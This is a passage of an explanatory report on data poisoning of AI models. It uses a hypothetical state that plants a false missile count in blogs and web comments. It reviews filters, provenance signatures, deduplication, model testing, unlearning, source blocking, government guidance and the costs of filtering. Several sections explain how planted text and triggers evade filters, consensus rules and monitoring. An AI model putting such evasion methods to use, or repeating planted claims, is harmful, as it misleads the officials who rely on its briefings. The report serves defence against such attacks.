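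Graf and colleagues propose more specific filters for planted comments. Developers could strip comments from pages before training, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Of the pages with comments that the researchers found, 85.2% run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could close many of them to anonymous posts. Graf and colleagues did not test these measures, and none would affect articles on Norland's own blogs.

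### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record shows where each document came from and what the developer did to it, but contains no assessment of the text itself. The NSA and its partner agencies advise keeping these records in a signed database that allows additions but no deletions or unrecorded changes. Banerjee and Aarne would also record the time of collection, every filter or edit, and, for machine-written text, which model wrote it.

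These records are most useful after someone exposes a campaign. If investigators find that Norland owns a dozen blogs, the developer can find every article it took from those blogs, including versions it rewrote, and identify the models trained on them. Planted comments are harder to trace because their records would give the address of the newspaper that hosted them.

NSA also recommends digital signatures. A signature starts with the same kind of hash that some image datasets now use to detect changed files:

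signature = Sign(private key, hash(file))

A file's owner can sign it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, the file is the one the owner signed, unless someone stole the key. This protects against an intruder who swaps a clean dataset for a poisoned one, or someone who takes over an expired web address and changes the images there.

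But this calculation never compares the number 40 with the number of missiles in Norland's bunkers. If Norland signs its own blog post, the signature is valid. If a developer signs its dataset after collecting the post, the signature certifies that the lie is unchanged since then. If an editor corrected 40 to 400, the file would be true but would fail the check. Encryption has the same limit, because it keeps outsiders from reading a file but doesn't change the file's claims.

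Content credentials are signed labels that record who made a piece of media and how they edited it. The NSA acknowledges that these labels give a reader context but can't establish that the content is true. The NSA also points out that crawled web pages have no original, reviewed copy whose hash a developer could check.

### Removing coordinated near-copies

Developers can find near-copies by counting shared word sequences, much as Waight and colleagues did with state media, but this method can miss paraphrases. "Norland has about 40 medium-range missiles" and "Norland's arsenal of medium-range missiles numbers roughly 40" make the same claim but share no three-word sequence, so software that removes near-copies this way would keep both.

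Zhang and colleagues found that removing duplicates from Common Crawl worked much better on repeated pages than on newly generated ones. One crawler trap reused a small set of pages under many addresses, and removing duplicates cut its saved pages from 179 to 55. Two other tools generated new text for each address or request, and removing duplicates eliminated only 16 of their 525 saved pages. Investigators also can't trace this generated text by searching for a known passage, because the wording changes each time.

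NSA suggests a consensus rule for crawled data, under which a developer trusts an item, such as an image and its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. An adversary would then have to poison many sites, which is hard if they belong to other people. But if the adversary can create the sites itself, each one it adds makes its false item more likely to be trusted. Writing a differently worded article for each site would cost very little, as Slocum and colleagues' experiment showed. A consensus rule would work better if it counted owners instead of websites, but Norland hides its ownership.

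### Testing the trained model

If planted text gets into the training data, the developer can still look for its effects in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish tests of a model's answers from tests of its internal numbers. They expect tests of answers to reveal a broad political bias fairly easily but to miss hidden triggers, because a tester is unlikely to guess the trigger phrase.

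A false missile count falls between these two cases. No secret phrase is needed to trigger it, so a tester can expose it with one plain question. But the tester must think to ask about Norland's missiles and know the right answer. A general benchmark won't help, since a planted error barely changed the MMLU score in Tian and Rizoiu's test.

A tester who only compares the probabilities a model gives to the true and false answers can pass a model that would put the lie in a briefing, so it is safer to have the model write full answers as well. In three families of models, Tian and Rizoiu found written answers that named the false capital even though the model had given the true one a higher probability, but they never found the reverse.

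Banerjee and Aarne say that inspecting a model's internal numbers can reveal some triggers that ordinary questions miss. The evidence is less encouraging for planted facts. Slocum and colleagues' classifier missed every false claim about events after the training data ended, and Norland's next missile test would be such an event.

The NSA advises operators to watch for sudden changes in a system's inputs and accuracy, which may indicate an attack, while slow changes more often come from ordinary shifts in the data. One wrong number about one country would cause neither kind of change, so this monitoring would miss it. The NSA also suggests combining several models, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers so that staff can check one model's work with another. Using several developers helps if someone has tampered with one company's model, but much less if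 the false information is on public blogs that every company's crawler can collect.

### Whether only retraining removes a planted claim

Souly and colleagues planted triggers in models and almost disabled one of them with later training. DFRLab cites their study but argues that once harmful content is in a model, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

Ordinary post-training also removed most of the planted brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, training on the true capitals restored nearly all of the correct direct answers. DFRLab's claim is therefore too strong if "fix" means that the model stops giving the false answer.

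The claim that planted text can't be undone is much easier to defend if undoing it means removing every effect. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, the corrected models named the right capitals but led to worse decisions than before. Zhang, Rando and colleagues could still measure planted beliefs after two rounds of post-training.

Unlearning methods, which adjust a model instead of retraining it, don't reliably remove behaviour learned from poisoned data either. *Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of unlearning, describes tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the methods were given only the poisoned examples to forget. That is the easiest case, because the developer knows exactly what to remove, but the methods still often failed across several kinds of attack and model.

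Retraining only works on poison the developer has found, a weakness DFRLab doesn't mention. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that a retrained model is not a reliable standard for a clean model when unidentified poison remains in the data. It also reports that existing unlearning methods get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the poison.

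Suppose that the training set contains 500 of Norland's pages and 50 pages with the correct figure, and that a model repeats each figure in proportion to its pages. The model gives the false figure 91% of the time. Investigators then find 300 of the planted pages, and the developer retrains the model from scratch without them. The new model learns from 200 false pages and 50 correct ones, and gives the false figure 80% of the time. To bring that rate below half, investigators would have to find more than 450 of the 500 planted pages.

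Adding accurate text might be cheaper than finding the planted pages. The NSA recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, though it notes that this works only during training. Under the same simple assumption, more than 450 additional correct pages would bring the false figure below half, even if nobody found any of the planted pages. But somebody has to know the correct number and be willing to publish it.

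A developer has good reason to retrain if it has found nearly all of the planted text and its model will advise on weapons purchases. If it has found one false answer but no source for it, it would learn little by retraining on the same data. It could instead correct the answer, then test related questions and decisions to see what the correction has missed or broken.

### Blocking sources during a web search

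Retrieval is easier to repair than a trained model. When an assistant searches the web, its operator can remove results from blocked sites before the model reads them. This takes effect at once and needs no training. DFRLab says this can mitigate poisoned search results, but its article includes no test of how well it works.

The closest evidence on whether blocking sources works is NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, in which some chatbots that no longer cited Pravda still repeated its stories from other sites. NewsGuard didn't establish whether the companies had blocked Pravda, but a block on one network could fail in the same way. New domains also escape a block until someone adds them to the list.

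A defence ministry could instead let its assistant search only approved sources, which would keep Norland's blogs out of the results. But the approved sources may contain nothing about Norland's missiles, and the assistant may then answer from what it learned in training. The ministry would have to instruct it to report when it finds no source, and test whether it does so.

### What governments ask for

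The guidance that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025 is mainly for organisations that use AI. It tells them to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before using it, and then to sign it. It also advises them to consider requiring a formal certificate from anyone who supplies data or a model. If they can't check web-crawled data properly, it advises them not to use it until there are better ways of establishing trust.

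The certificate covers only compromised data that the supplier knows about. A developer could honestly sign one while its model contained Norland's figure, because nobody had yet exposed the blogs. NSA's request for evidence is more demanding, and ideally developers would describe their filtering methods and provide test results showing how well those methods work.

Existing security standards leave the same gap. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), an Atlantic Council report, compared seven kinds of AI data and software with established standards, such as NIST's catalogue of security controls and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. Measures such as access controls, encryption and continuous monitoring already cover many of the risks, including theft, but they don't adequately cover poisoned training data or hidden behaviours planted in a model. For example, access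 controls that keep intruders out of a database wouldn't stop Norland's text, because the developer's own crawler collects it.

Sherman recommends that organisations investigate their suppliers' security, an approach he calls "Know Your Supplier", and follow new research on filtering. Investigating suppliers would help a ministry avoid a careless data broker, but it would not help much if a supplier with good security collected false information from the public web.

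This is advice, and the binding rules that touch on the subject are narrower. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a developer can comply fully while training on Norland's blogs. In the United States, NSA cites Executive Order 14179, which directs government bodies to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NSA applies this to statistical bias, but a planted falsehood, such as a wrong missile count, need not be ideological. Neither rule requires developers to show that they have looked for planted falsehoods.

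A government can make the advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into contracts. Norland's neighbour could refuse to buy a model unless the developer keeps provenance records, lets a cleared inspector search them, and supplies results from filter tests. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government produce such results by organising exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. These exercises would measure commercial developers' defences, which the experiments on public filters can't do.

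### What the defences cost

Planted pages are so rare that even a good filter removes mostly genuine ones. Suppose Norland has planted 2,000 pages in a dataset of 10 billion, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly removing 0.1% of the rest. It removes 1,980 planted pages and about 10 million genuine ones, or roughly 5,000 genuine pages for each planted one.

A developer might accept that loss if it fell evenly across the web, but filters remove some kinds of text far more than others. FineWeb's filters kept only 0.3% of the genuine technical documentation that Zhang and colleagues tested, but a much larger share of Poison Fountain's faulty articles. Filters built for English discard pages in every other language, which made up more than 70% of the team's Common Crawl sample.

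For languages with few speakers, removing state-controlled outlets and keeping them both cause problems. Removing them from the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 would shrink an already small collection by about a tenth, while keeping them would let a government control a large share of the text a model learns from. Graf and colleagues warn that such languages may be easier to saturate, which adds to the pressure for strict filters even though these languages have the least text to spare.

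Filters may also remove reports from the people best placed to contradict a government. For example, an engineer in Norland might count 400 missiles and report the number on an anonymous blog. Like Norland's fake blogs, the engineer's blog is new, has no known owner and cites no established source, so a source list that excludes unknown sites would remove both. If authors had to sign their work with a verified identity, the engineer could go to prison for reporting the count.

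Someone has to decide which sources count as propaganda, and judgments differ. The rating of Voice of America's parent agency, for example, has changed. A developer that uses such ratings also adopts their errors and changes. If a government draws up the list of propaganda sources, it can remove its critics from a model's training data while claiming to protect the public.

Outsiders could check for such abuse if developers published their data and filters. But Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep filters confidential, because an adversary who can run a filter will adjust its text until it passes. This secrecy also prevents researchers from finding out whether a filter has deleted most of the Uyghur web or let in Norland's blogs.

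One of Banerjee and Aarne's own proposals could ease this conflict. They suggest that developers plant known bad samples in their data to check that the filters still catch them. An outside auditor could supply these samples, along with genuine pages written in small languages or by dissidents, and publish how many of each the filter kept. This would show the public what the filter does without revealing how it works. The results would still depend on which samples the auditor chose and on whether the developer ran the filter it actually uses.

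### Checking a claim before a decision

The neighbour's ministry can't inspect most of these defences, so it has to assume that some planted text has passed them all. It can't check every sentence an assistant writes, but for a decision as large as the interceptor purchase, it can check the few claims the decision depends on.

1. **Find the decisive claims.** The analyst changes the missile count in the briefing from 40 to 400 and sees whether the recommendation changes. General statements need the same treatment. If the briefing would read differently without the sentence "Norland's missile force is badly maintained", that sentence is decisive too, since a model can repeat a planted story after losing the planted number.
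2. **Trace each one to a source outside the model.** This means a satellite image, an intercepted order, an official record or a person who was in a position to know. A link from the chatbot is a place to start looking. Another chatbot's agreement is not a source, and neither is an internal report that someone drafted with AI. If the trail ends at the model, the analyst removes the claim or marks it as unsupported.
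3. **Check whether the sources are independent.** The analyst looks for the earliest appearance of the claim, and for shared wording, errors and owners. Six blogs and an encyclopedia entry that all go back to one post are one source, as the reviews of the fitness tracker that didn't exist showed. A satellite image and an intercepted order are better evidence together, because Norland would have to fake each of them separately.
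4. **Ask who gains if the ministry believes it.** Norland gains from a low count, and a company that sells interceptors gains from a high one. This doesn't make either figure false. But a party that would publish the same number whatever the truth has given the ministry no evidence, so the analyst needs a source with different interests or one that would be hard to fake.

The analyst may not find an independent source before the deadline, especially on a secret subject. The official should then choose a plan that is tolerable whether Norland has 40 missiles or 400, such as ordering a first batch of interceptors with an option to buy more. This will cost more than the best plan for either number, but the extra expense is a smaller loss than going to war with a plan based on the wrong number.

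The procedure also takes time, and people in a hurry will skip it. Hershkovitz recommends exercises that test how analysts and officials behave when an AI system's answers are plausible but unreliable. The ministry could put a false missile count into the assistant used for such an exercise and check how many final briefings still contain it.
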